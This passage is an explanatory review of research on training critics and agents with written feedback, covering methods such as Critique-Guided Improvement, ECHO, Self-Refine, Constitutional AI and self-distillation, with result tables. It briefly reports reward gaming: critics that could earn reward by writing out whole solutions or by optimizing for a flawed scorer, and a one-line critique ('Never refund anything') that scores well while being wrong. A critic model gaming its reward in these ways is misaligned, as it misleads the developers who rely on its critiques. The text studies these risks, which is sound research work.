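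On questions about supplied passages, a critic built this way from Qwen3-4B raised another Qwen3-4B's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9%, while critiques from Kimi K3 raised it only to 29.1%. A critic trained only on questions that required searching Wikipedia also raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate in customer service, from 50.3% to 58.1% on retail tasks and from 74.4% to 78.1% on airline tasks. The main drawback is that developers need 16 continuations for every stopping point and must be able to restore the environment to exactly the same state each time.

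A critique can produce a success without being true or narrow. For example, "Never refund anything" would score 1 on the non-refundable ticket, and Caddie does not test the same critique on refundable tickets. Polezhaev and colleagues also warn that on self-contained problems, such as mathematical reasoning, the critic's best strategy for earning reward can be to write out the whole solution for the agent to copy. They add that their experiments do not establish that written feedback is generally better than numerical scores.

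### Training the critic and the agent to work together

Critique-Guided Improvement, the method in *The Lighthouse of Language*, trains both the agent and the critic. At every step, the agent proposes five possible actions. The critic judges whether each is possible, helps with the task and avoids wasted effort, then grades it from "Excellent" to "Very Poor" and suggests a revision. The agent reads these critiques and chooses what to do.

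To train the critic, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write critiques with access to an expert's solution. They kept only the critiques from runs that earned full marks and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on them. This filter is weaker than Caddie's test because an agent can succeed despite a bad critique, and the filter doesn't compare the critique with alternatives.

They tested the critic in a simulated online shop (WebShop) and two text games, one with elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and one about making Minecraft items (TextCraft). In each row below, the agent is the same untrained Llama-3-8B, and scores are out of 100.

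| Source of feedback | WebShop | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| The agent itself | 1.5 | 10.1 | 19.0 | 10.2 |
| A model that gives numerical scores | 30.4 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o | 17.8 | 33.1 | 46.0 | 32.3 |
| The trained critic | 56.8 | 68.5 | 59.0 | 61.4 |

The small trained critic beat the much more capable GPT-4o by a wide margin. Yang and colleagues conclude that written critiques are more effective than numerical signals, but the table doesn't isolate the value of naming a fault, because the critic also proposed better actions, which a numerical score cannot do. They drew 350 training tasks from ScienceWorld's test set, so the ScienceWorld results may be too favorable if the evaluation included any of those tasks.

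Yang and colleagues also trained the agent. Over three rounds, it worked with the critic's advice, and they fine-tuned it on the successful runs and on examples of critiques followed by good actions. With the critic still advising it, the agent then averaged 74.2, compared with 58.2 for an agent that learned only from its own successful runs, without a critic. Almost all of the advantage came from ScienceWorld and TextCraft, and on WebShop the agent without a critic did slightly better. Leaving out the critique examples cut the average after the first round from 68.5 to 50.4, which suggests that agents have to learn to use critiques.

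### Advice without commands

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, small models act as critics for larger coding agents. Every five or ten steps, the critic checks the trajectory for 12 types of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and writes a sentence or two of guidance. Under its instructions, it may point out that an approach isn't working but may not suggest commands or code changes. It must also assume that the agent is on track unless there is clear evidence of a problem, because needless criticism can make an agent second-guess itself and loop.

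The best trained critic for each of the six agents raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems it solved by 5.6 to 16 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B's share, for example, rose from 20.4% to 34.8%, but fell to 16.8% with an untrained critic of the same size. The trained critics also cost little to run. With one of them, Qwen3-Next-80B solved more problems, and its total cost fell from $0.08 to $0.03 per task because it needed fewer steps.

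Gandhi and colleagues left specific actions out of the critiques for two reasons. The agent is better at writing code than the small critic, so detailed instructions might replace good decisions with worse ones. Agents also copy what the critic writes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was free to give details as the critic, more than 30% of the lines in the agent's final patch came straight from the critique in 23 of 50 tasks, compared with one task when the advice was high-level. When Claude suggested several possible fixes without choosing between them, the agent could pick the wrong one and submit it with confidence.

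The evidence for withholding specific actions from a critique is mixed. Qwen3-32B benefited from copying a strong critic, solving 40.6% of the problems with Claude's detailed advice and 26.8% with Claude's high-level advice. For the small critics, training with high-level advice was better by 1.2 points with one agent and 0.6 with another, or six and three problems out of 500. Withholding actions therefore seems sensible when the critic is weaker than the agent, but it lowers the agent's success rate when the critic is stronger. Withholding them also makes the results easier to interpret, since an agent that succeeds after high-level advice has worked out the fix itself.

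### Critics that go out of date

As an agent learns, it makes different mistakes, and a critic that was useful at the start may keep warning about problems the agent no longer has. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, address this with ECHO, a method that trains the agent and the critic at the same time. The agent makes an attempt, which receives a score between 0 and 1. The critic writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again with each. The agent's training favors the retries with the highest scores, and the critic's favors the critiques that led to the most improvement. If the score was $s_o$ before the critique and $s_r$ after it, the critic's reward is

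$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}$$

The reward is negative if the retry was worse. The logarithm makes an improvement count for more when the earlier attempt was already good. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29, while going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. Without the logarithm, the critic would get little reward for finding the last small fault in a nearly correct attempt.

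The critiques became more specific during training. In WebShop, the share that pinpointed an error or decision rose from 13% to 42%, while the share that gave general advice fell from 62% to 9%. The agent's retries also resolved the problem raised in the critique more often, going from about 75% of the time early in training to 95% late in training, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Retrying without a critique gained less than one point at every stage, so the second chance alone does not explain the improvement.

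Li and colleagues tested whether critics become outdated by repeating the training with a critic that never changed. For an agent built on Qwen3-4B, the final ScienceWorld score fell from 82.9 to 68.6, well below the 79.1 it reached with ordinary reinforcement learning and no critic. But the frozen critic seems to have been the base model with no training in critique, so the drop may be due as much to that lack of training as to the critic becoming outdated.

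Polezhaev and colleagues ran a cleaner test, which showed that critics can go out of date, but not on every task. They trained a Qwen3-4B agent to answer questions about supplied passages until its score stopped improving, at 49.7%. A critic trained with the earlier version of the agent then added only 2 points, while a new critic trained with the improved agent added 13.9. When the agent had to search Wikipedia instead, the old critic did slightly better than the new one.

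ECHO took 11% to 25% longer to train than reinforcement learning without a critic. It also depends entirely on the score, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the score is wrong, the critic may learn to optimize for the scoring system instead of finding real faults. Their prompt tells the critic to treat the official result as "absolutely correct and final." That instruction would mislead the critic on tasks as defective as some of the airline ones.

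## Using a critique in the next attempt

The simplest way to use a critique is to show it to the agent and let the agent try again. For the refund, developers would restore a test database to its earlier state, then give the model one long prompt containing the customer's request, the failed trajectory and the critique about the fare rules. They would not change the model's weights. A live airline often can't retry, because the $620 has already reached the customer's card. The method suits testing, and work such as coding, where the agent can discard a failed attempt.

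Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described an early form of this loop. One model wrote an answer, critiqued it and revised it, for up to four rounds. If $x$ is the task, $y_t$ an attempt and $f_t$ the critique of that attempt, the next attempt is

$$y_{t+1} = M(x,\, y_0, f_0,\, \ldots,\, y_t, f_t)$$

The model $M$ is the same in every round, and only the text it reads gets longer.

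Madaan and colleagues also compared specific critiques, such as "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop", with generic ones, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code". ChatGPT sped up 24.8% of programs when it revised without a critique, 26.0% with a generic one and 27.5% with a specific one. Across this task and two writing tasks, generic critiques produced 44% to 72% of the improvement that specific ones did.

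The loop barely improved results on math problems because ChatGPT found no fault in 94% of its own answers. The gain rose to more than five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. A bare rejection can therefore help a model that hasn't detected its own mistake.

### Retrying after a rejection or a critique

The Critique-GRPO study, published as *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about training, but the researchers first tested the three kinds of feedback described earlier on plain retries. They took three models already trained with reinforcement learning and collected the problems that each model got wrong in all four of its attempts. Each model then retried these problems after seeing its wrong solutions with one kind of feedback. The table gives the share of these problems that each model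 solved in at least one retry.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 7.1% | 8.7% | 11.2% |
| The same, plus the right answer | 6.9% | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Step-by-step critique | 55.4% | 20.0% | 67.0% |

The step-by-step critiques did far better, even though GPT-4o wrote a usable one for only 50% to 66% of the wrong solutions. They also did more than name the fault. The example that Zhang and colleagues print identifies the bad steps, outlines a correct method and ends with the right answer. Since the answer alone added almost nothing, the benefit must have come from the explanation, the suggested method or both.

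The middle row of the table is strange. A program checked only the final answer, so a model could have passed by copying the answer it had just read, but these models mostly failed. They may have been bad at using short messages. If so, a bare rejection would be more useful to a better model than it appears in the table.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models, giving them up to five attempts at each task and feedback after every failure. The table shows the average number of problems that four of these models solved across three runs, out of 40 from the programming benchmark HumanEval Pro. In the first column, the models made five separate attempts without seeing earlier ones.

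| Model | No feedback | Bare rejection | Details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

When told that its code had failed, Sonnet could often work out why, but Qwen3 Coder Flash did not benefit from the same message. Here Sonnet and Gemini also gained the most from the details of a failed test, presumably because they could act on them, even though the earlier arithmetic implies that a model that guesses well has less to learn from a critic. These details are not a full critique, but they reveal part of what the grader will check.

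Yen and colleagues compared bare rejections with critiques on tasks that require specialist knowledge, where a grader checks each answer against a list of requirements. They measured what share of the requirements failed by the first answer were met by the best later answer. Five models fixed 34.4% of these failures after bare rejections and 36.5% when they started over from scratch. Critiques raised the figure to 73.8% when the critic had seen the grading criteria, but when it hadn't, the figure was 36.8%, about the same as starting over. Similarly, a refund critic that has never read the fare rules may help no more than "Incorrect" would.

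The better repair rate came with few visible new failures. In their best later answer, the models broke about 2% of the requirements their first answer had met, whether they received informed critiques, bare rejections or no feedback. But this measure is lenient, because an answer that broke many of those requirements was unlikely to be the best one.

### Counting the needless changes

Grammar correction allows a stricter test of whether a change is narrow. Most of a sentence is usually fine, the model should repair the errors and leave everything else alone, and a program can compare every edit with a reference correction. *Precision* is the share of the model's edits that were right, and *recall* is the share of the needed edits that it made. The usual summary score gives more weight to precision:

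$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times P \times R}{0.25 \times P + R}$$

An edit lowers precision if it changes something that was already correct or repairs a real error badly. A bare rejection might provoke the first kind of edit. For example, a refund agent might needlessly start issuing vouchers.

In *CriticGEC*, Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for Chinese grammar. A second model, Qwen3-8B, corrected each sentence, received feedback and revised once. In one version of the experiment, the feedback was only "Incorrect; please try again" or "The answer is correct"; in another, it was the critic's full comments. The last two columns below, calculated from the precision and recall, show roughly how many right and wrong edits the model made for every 100 edits the sentences needed.

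| Feedback | Precision | Recall | $F_{0.5}$ | Right edits | Wrong edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.73 | 11.53 | 19.03 | 12 | 39 |
| Critique from an untrained Qwen3-8B | 20.37 | 8.42 | 15.87 | 8 | 33 |
| Bare verdict | 20.05 | 14.12 | 18.50 | 14 | 56 |
| Full critique | 47.62 | 42.22 | 46.44 | 42 | 46 |

Chang and colleagues say the bare verdict raised recall slightly and reduced precision sharply, though both moved by a little under three points. The edit counts show the problem more clearly. When the model was told only that it was wrong, it changed more of the sentence and made six or seven additional wrong edits for each additional right one. With the full critique, it made about one additional wrong edit for every four additional right ones. This is some of the most direct evidence that an unexplained rejection causes needless changes and that an explanation prevents many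 of them.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of naming the fault, because the full critiques also propose a fix and often point out what to leave alone. In one training example, a model had needlessly replaced "dealing a fatal blow" with a synonym, and the critique included advice to keep the original wording. Chang and colleagues also kept a training critique only if a model that read it produced exactly the reference sentence, which favors critiques that spell out the fix. The earlier experiment with planted errors is a cleaner test of naming the fault alone, and the gain there was much smaller.

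How much the critique helps also depends on which model is revising. A version of Qwen3-8B already trained on grammar correction gained 6.5 points of recall from the critiques, and its precision hardly changed. But a model revising with critiques from the untrained critic scored lower than it did with no feedback.

Asking for several critiques can make the changes narrower. Chang and colleagues drew four critiques of the same correction, had the model revise once for each, and kept only the edits that appeared in at least three of the four revisions. Precision rose from 47.6 to 54.8, while recall fell from 42.2 to 40.0. More rounds of critique also helped, especially with weaker models, but the critic sometimes reversed its own recommendations. For one sentence it recommended "a foundation for", then "a safeguard for", then "a foundation for" again, although both were acceptable.

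### Why good critiques fail

A model may also read a correct critique and still get the answer wrong. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens under nearly ideal conditions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the critiques with access to the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution. A program hid the final answer if a critique revealed it. The model receiving the critiques then had up to ten rounds to correct itself.

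Models scored much higher with the critiques than with only the message "The answer is wrong!" Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on a set of competition math problems (AIME 2024) with the critiques, 26.7 points more than with the bare message. But no model scored as high as it would have if it had used all the feedback. On the same problems, even the best models fell 15% to 25% short of that score, and most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

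To find out why, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved by the cause of failure. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback, depending on the subject and on whether Claude reasoned at length first, and most of the rest to faults in the critiques. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of these labels.

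On multiple-choice questions, the models often went back to the same one or two options after those had been rejected. With four options, a model that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt at the latest. Making the models generate 25 answers and discarding any they had already tried helped, but they still didn't get every question right.

Jiang and colleagues could not find the cause of this resistance. Models were no more resistant when they were confident in their first answer, when the question concerned something famous, or when the problem took many steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't explain the resistance. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones solve many more of the problems on the first attempt.

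The more recent models in the Seq@K study still often failed to address all of the feedback they received. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. It labeled 44% of the revisions as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it, and 22% as addressing none. Labels from a second model, Claude Sonnet, matched 80% of those in a sample.

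Some revisions didn't fix the fault that the critique named. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an advisor on side jobs and had instructions to decline unrelated questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. The feedback explained that it should have declined. In each of its four revisions, GPT-5.2 repeated its argument about painting and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions.

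A model can describe a fault correctly and still repeat it. In a coding task, Qwen3 Coder Flash gave a function the wrong name. The prompt never specified the right one, but the failed tests showed it. On its fourth attempt, the model wrote that the names didn't match, then kept the old name.

Other revisions fixed what the critique named but broke something else. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. Its first review failed four of them, and its fourth failed only the requirement to flag damaging generalizations about groups. The fifth review flagged them but also offered to rewrite material that it should have escalated, which failed a requirement the fourth had met, and GPT-5.2 never passed the task. Such failures were common on tasks with many requirements and less common in coding. Because a failed revision may have done everything the critic asked,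 a success rate alone can't show whether a model follows critiques.

### Repeating a failed call

When an agent tries again, developers leave the failed attempt in its context so that it can see what went wrong, but language models also tend to copy text from their context. In one run that Gumaan (2026) recorded, a small agent sent a file-writing tool an argument that the tool could not read. It then repeated the same call four more times, getting a new error message each time, until it ran out of steps.

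*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a simple model of how much this could cost. An agent must complete $T$ steps in a row and fails each with probability $\varepsilon_0$ in a fresh context, or a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$ when its context contains a failed attempt. Its chances of success are then

$$p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$$

Fitting the model to results on SWE-bench Verified gives a per-step error rate on retries ($\varepsilon_1$) that is 7.1 times the rate on first attempts ($\varepsilon_0$). In a ten-step task with a 1% error rate per step, that increase would reduce the chance of success from 90% to 48%. However, agents retry only the tasks they have failed, which tend to be harder, so a higher error rate on retries doesn't prove that the text of the failed attempt caused it.

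Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect of the text directly. Let $C$ be everything an agent has read before a tool call, $a$ the call that fails and $o$ the error message. The *corrective gain* compares the probability $\pi$ that the model gives to that same call before and after the failure enters its context:

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

If the agent learns from the error, the call becomes less likely and $G$ is positive. To find out why $G$ might be negative, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, $o_0$, such as "Call recorded." This splits the change into two terms:

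$$-G = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, o_0)}{\pi(a \mid C)}}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, o)}{\pi(a \mid C, a, o_0)}}_{\text{meaning}}$$

The copying term is the effect of having the call in the context at all, and the meaning term is the effect of learning that the call failed. A model that understood the error and acted on it would have a large negative meaning term.

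Gumaan tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. $G$ was negative for all six, so seeing a call fail made them *more* likely to write it again. In a simulated office with twelve tools, the average chance of choosing the failed call from a fixed set of four rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The correct call, also in the set, became more likely too because it shared most of its text with the failed one, but its chance rose much less.

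The wording of the failed call accounted for 83% of the effect. The meaning term was small, and on tool calls it even slightly favored repetition. When the models repaired Python programs, the error messages steered them away from the faulty code, but the tendency to copy it was far stronger.

If copying is the main cause, a better explanation of the error should not stop the repetition. Consistent with this, neither a longer message naming the argument the model should have used nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from the diagnosis. Gumaan argues that the agent still needs the diagnosis to find the right call, which this measure does not capture.

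Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks on its own.

| What the agent saw after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% |
| A description in place of the call | 33% | 16% |
| Nothing, because the failed step was deleted | 33% | 80% |
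| The call and the error, with exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failed step produced the most repetition. The agent always chose its most likely next words, so when it saw the same text as before, it wrote the same call. Describing or blocking the call reduced repetition but did not help the agent solve more tasks. When Gumaan blocked exact repeats in the file-writing task, the agent kept the bad call and attached pieces of the error message to it. The instruction not to repeat did raise the success rate from 33% to 42%, but this is a difference of only two tasks out of 24, and Gumaan could not identify why it occurred.

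Within each family of models, the larger ones were less affected. A line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on it. The closest evidence on larger models comes from Yen and colleagues, who counted how often a revised program was identical to the one that had just failed. This happened 48% of the time with Qwen3 Coder Flash, 6% with DeepSeek V3.2, and never with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. These counts don't distinguish copying from reaching the same wrong answer twice, but they suggest exact repetition is mostly a problem of weaker models.

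Hiding the failed attempt may even make capable models perform worse. When Yen and colleagues replaced earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on medical questions and by 6 to 7 points on specialist and research tasks, though it hardly changed in coding. A developer who wants to show the refund agent a critique without the failed refund call would have to test the agent's model both with and without that call.

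## Training on the revised attempt

A critique in the prompt helps an agent only while it is there. Developers can make the correction last by training the agent on its own revision:

1. The agent attempts a task and fails.
2. A critic writes a critique.
3. The agent, or a second model, revises the attempt with the critique in view, often several times.
4. A test or a judge selects a revision.
5. The developers train the agent to produce that revision from the original request alone.

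The simplest way to do the last step is supervised fine-tuning. For the refund, it would increase

$$\log \pi(y_1 \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the customer's request, $y_1$ is the selected revision, in which the agent checks the fare rules and declines, and $\pi$ is the model's probability of writing it. The critique does not appear in this formula. It influenced which revision the developers collected, and then they threw it away.

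Without the critique, the example doesn't include the reason for the correction or its scope, so the model may learn to refuse $620 refunds, or all refunds, instead of checking the fare rules. The example also provides no evidence about the other three suspicions, because an agent that declines never chooses a payment method, pays out more than $500 or quotes a processing time. More examples can restore some of this information. Refusals at other prices would count against a rule about $620, and approved refunds of refundable tickets would count against refusing every request. But developers who collect only failures may not have approved refunds to include, because if the agent's usual mistake is to refund too readily, nearly every revision will end in a refusal.

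### Early results with summaries and code

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tried this method on summaries of Reddit posts. They wrote critiques of 100 summaries by InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. InstructGPT then wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and the researchers kept the one closest in meaning to the critique, as measured by another model. They trained GPT-3 on these revisions. Human evaluators preferred its summaries to those by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a GPT-3 trained on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points because the test used only 100 posts.

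The method needed a large model. In a preliminary test, models had to delete up to three named offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and none of the smaller versions reached 9%.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) named the method imitation learning from language feedback and repeated it with up to 5,000 critiques. Paid annotators wrote the critiques, each describing the most important shortcoming of a summary. With such varied critiques, choosing the revision closest in meaning to the critique no longer beat choosing at random, so the researchers asked the model whether each revision had incorporated the critique and kept the one with the most confident "yes."

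They also checked how much the critiques improved the revisions. The last column gives the share of summaries that fixed the main fault the critique named.

| Revision | Preferred to the original summary | Fixed the main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Without the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

The critique added only 4.5 points to the preference for the revised summary, but almost 19 points to the share of revisions that fixed the named fault. A score for overall quality can therefore miss much of a critique's effect. The training data also has a weakness, since the last row shows that about four in ten of the selected revisions left the main fault in place.

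Training on the revisions gave modest results. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to a better set of human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after training on the human summaries and 27.3% after training on the unrevised ones, with standard errors of 1.7 points. Preferences between pairs of summaries were more useful than the critiques. Using a scoring model trained on those preferences to pick the best of 64 InstructGPT summaries beat every version that relied on fine-tuning alone. Combining the scoring model with the critique-trained model raised the preference rate to 50.8%.

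Programs make better test cases than summaries because software tests can reject a bad revision. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that was supposed to add up the three smallest positive numbers in a list but did not exclude zeros and negative numbers. The critique pointed this out, and a one-line repair removed them.

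Chen and colleagues used 44 human repairs like this one to train a copy of CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, to follow critiques. They then gave the copy critiques of failed programs from 128 tasks that the original model had never solved. For 61% of these tasks, it produced a repair that passed the tests, which yielded 78 training examples. After training on these examples, the original model solved 36% of new tasks with a single program, up from 26%. Training on human repairs gave 33%, and training on the dataset's own solutions gave 22%. The researchers suggest that the copy's repairs were easier to learn from because they resembled code that the model already wrote.

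The researchers tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by shuffling them between programs. Before any training, CodeGen-Mono repaired 13.8% of its failed programs within ten tries with the right critique, but only 4.0% with a critique of another program. Repairs also failed more often when the critique listed several bugs, although those programs may have been harder to fix.

The results were much worse when InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the repairs. The trained model solved 19% or 25% of the tasks, depending on the prompt, which is less than it solved before training. In a sample of 50 InstructGPT critiques, 14% identified nothing to fix in a broken program and 8% were irrelevant. InstructGPT's repairs were often correct even when the critique was wrong, so a successful revision doesn't prove that the critique identified the fault.

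### Good revisions after inaccurate critiques

Anthropic found the same thing on a much larger scale when it tried to make a chatbot less harmful. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model trained only to be helpful about 183,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The model critiqued each answer against a written principle, for example by identifying anything dangerous or illegal in it, and then revised the answer. It went through four rounds of critique and revision per prompt, each with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

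The researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions from all four rounds. They also included ordinary helpful answers to keep the model helpful, an early safeguard against overly broad correction. A second stage used reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues report that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, and that the revisions were generally less harmful anyway. In one of their examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision solves the problem by advising against stealing and suggesting food banks. The second revision adds that stealing is illegal, but the third critique complains that the model should have pointed this out. The fourth critique objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though the user never mentioned any, and the model removes the statement that theft is illegal. A model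 trained on revisions from every round can also learn from needless changes like this one, made in response to a mistaken critique.

Asking for a revision without a critique made small models' revisions more harmful but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The request still named the general fault, because it was an instruction to remove harmful, unethical or illegal content, so this result doesn't show that large models can do without having the fault named. They could apparently work out how the instruction applied to a particular answer. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they can make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

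With each round of revision, the answers scored higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness. The researchers wanted some of that decline, since an answer that helps someone steal is harmful. The scores don't show how much of the decline came from losing useful advice.

### Better second attempts without better first attempts

Developers could apply ordinary reinforcement learning to the whole exchange, rewarding both the first attempt and the revision, instead of fine-tuning on selected revisions. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on logic puzzles, math problems and creative writing in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote critiques of up to 200 words.

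In Knights and Knaves puzzles, each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who. Song and colleagues trained the learner with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. The trained model solved 35.2% of the puzzles on its first attempt and 63.6% on its second, when it could see a critique. A model trained on single attempts without critiques solved 37.3% on its first attempt. The first model had therefore learned to use critiques, but it did no better than the second when neither had one.

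The gap was even larger on puzzles about finding the shortest path through a grid, with 83.6% on the second attempt and 38.4% on the first. But it almost disappeared on a third type of puzzle, Binary Matrix, where the solver calculates distances between cells in a grid. Two-attempt training there produced 95.0% on the first attempt, compared with 12.5% for training on single attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore carry the benefit of critiques over to the first attempt, but not reliably.

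An airline that can't take back a refund needs the first attempt to be right.

### Why the baseline comes from first attempts

Song and colleagues developed two methods for improving the first attempt. In the first, self-distillation, the model learns to give its revision as its first answer. The model makes $N$ attempts at a problem $x_0$, receives a critique of each and writes a revision of each. If revision $y_1^i$ earns reward $r_1^i$, the training step is

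$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_1^i - b\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1^i \mid x_0)$$

The part after the brackets is the change to the weights $\theta$ that would make the revision more likely. The model wrote the revision after being given the critique, but this step changes the revision's probability given only the problem. The number in brackets sets the size of the change, and a negative number makes the revision less likely. Each revision gets one number, whereas some other forms of self-distillation give feedback token by token. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts continues alongside this step.

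The instructions for the revision also tell the model to write a fresh solution that doesn't mention the critique or the previous attempt. Otherwise, it would learn to refer to a conversation that never took place.

The baseline $b$ is the reward that a revision has to beat. GRPO would normally use the average reward of the revisions, which causes a problem when the critiques work well. Suppose the model gets two of eight attempts right, then gets all eight revisions right. The revisions' average reward is 1, so each has a weight of $1 - 1 = 0$. The model learns nothing from them, although it can solve the problem only a quarter of the time without a critique.

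If the baseline is the average of the *first* attempts, $b$ is 0.25 and each correct revision has a weight of 0.75. A failed revision would have a weight of −0.25, so training would make it less likely. Once every first attempt succeeds, $b$ reaches 1 and further correct revisions have no effect.

This problem would come up often. If each revision succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ revisions earn the same reward, and so have no effect under the usual baseline, is

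$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

With groups of eight, which Song and colleagues used, the chance that the model learns nothing from a group of revisions is less than 1% when half the revisions succeed but 66% when 95% of them do. The more helpful the critic, the more often this would happen.

A second difficulty is that the model would almost never have written some of the revisions without the critique. In theory, training should correct for this by weighting each revision by its probability without the critique, divided by its probability with it. On a set of competition math problems, the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of more than $10^{61}$. Weights that extreme make training unstable, so Song and colleagues left them out and accepted some bias. In their tests, this worked better than using weights of limited size.

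Imitation learning from language feedback is a special case of this method in which the baseline is zero. It gives all correct revisions the same weight and ignores failed ones. In Song and colleagues' comparison, a version of it did worse than self-distillation with the first-attempt baseline.

### Learning to predict the critique

The second method, feedback modeling, makes direct use of the critique. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts continues, but the model also learns to predict what the critic will write about its first attempt. For a critique $c_0$ of attempt $y_0$, training reduces

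$$-\log \pi_\theta(c_0 \mid x_0, y_0)$$

The same idea underlies training on critiques of agents' tool use. This term never shows the model a corrected answer, but Song and colleagues argue that predicting critiques still improves its answers because rewards are so rare at first. Before training, the model earned a reward on only 5.8% of its attempts at the Knights and Knaves puzzles, whereas even a failed attempt can receive a critique. They prove that when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts succeed, a learner that relies on rewards alone needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to estimate reliably which way to adjust its weights. The proof uses a simplified model and applies only early in training, while the learner still behaves much as it did at the start.

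The argument also fits the earlier experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, whose agents benefited from explanations only when they learned to predict them.

With feedback modeling, the model can also critique its own work after training. Song and colleagues let it critique and revise its answers to Knights and Knaves puzzles and math problems for up to five rounds without an outside critic. Its scores improved, mostly in the first few rounds.

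### Results with and without the content of the critique

Both methods produced much better first attempts on the puzzles. The table gives the share of problems each model solved on its first attempt, without seeing a critique. The model in the third column was trained with critiques and second attempts but without either of the new methods.

| Task | Untrained | Reward only | Reward and critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
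|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

The gains were much smaller on MATH500, a collection of competition problems, whichever of the two sets of math problems the model trained on. One likely reason is that the test puzzles closely resembled the training puzzles, since a program generated both, while the math problems in the test differed more from those in training.

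On story writing, self-distillation scored 8.80 out of 10 and feedback modeling 8.40, compared with 6.83 for reward alone. But Feedback Descent, a method that uses critiques to rewrite the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, scored 8.25. It solved only 5.5% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles.

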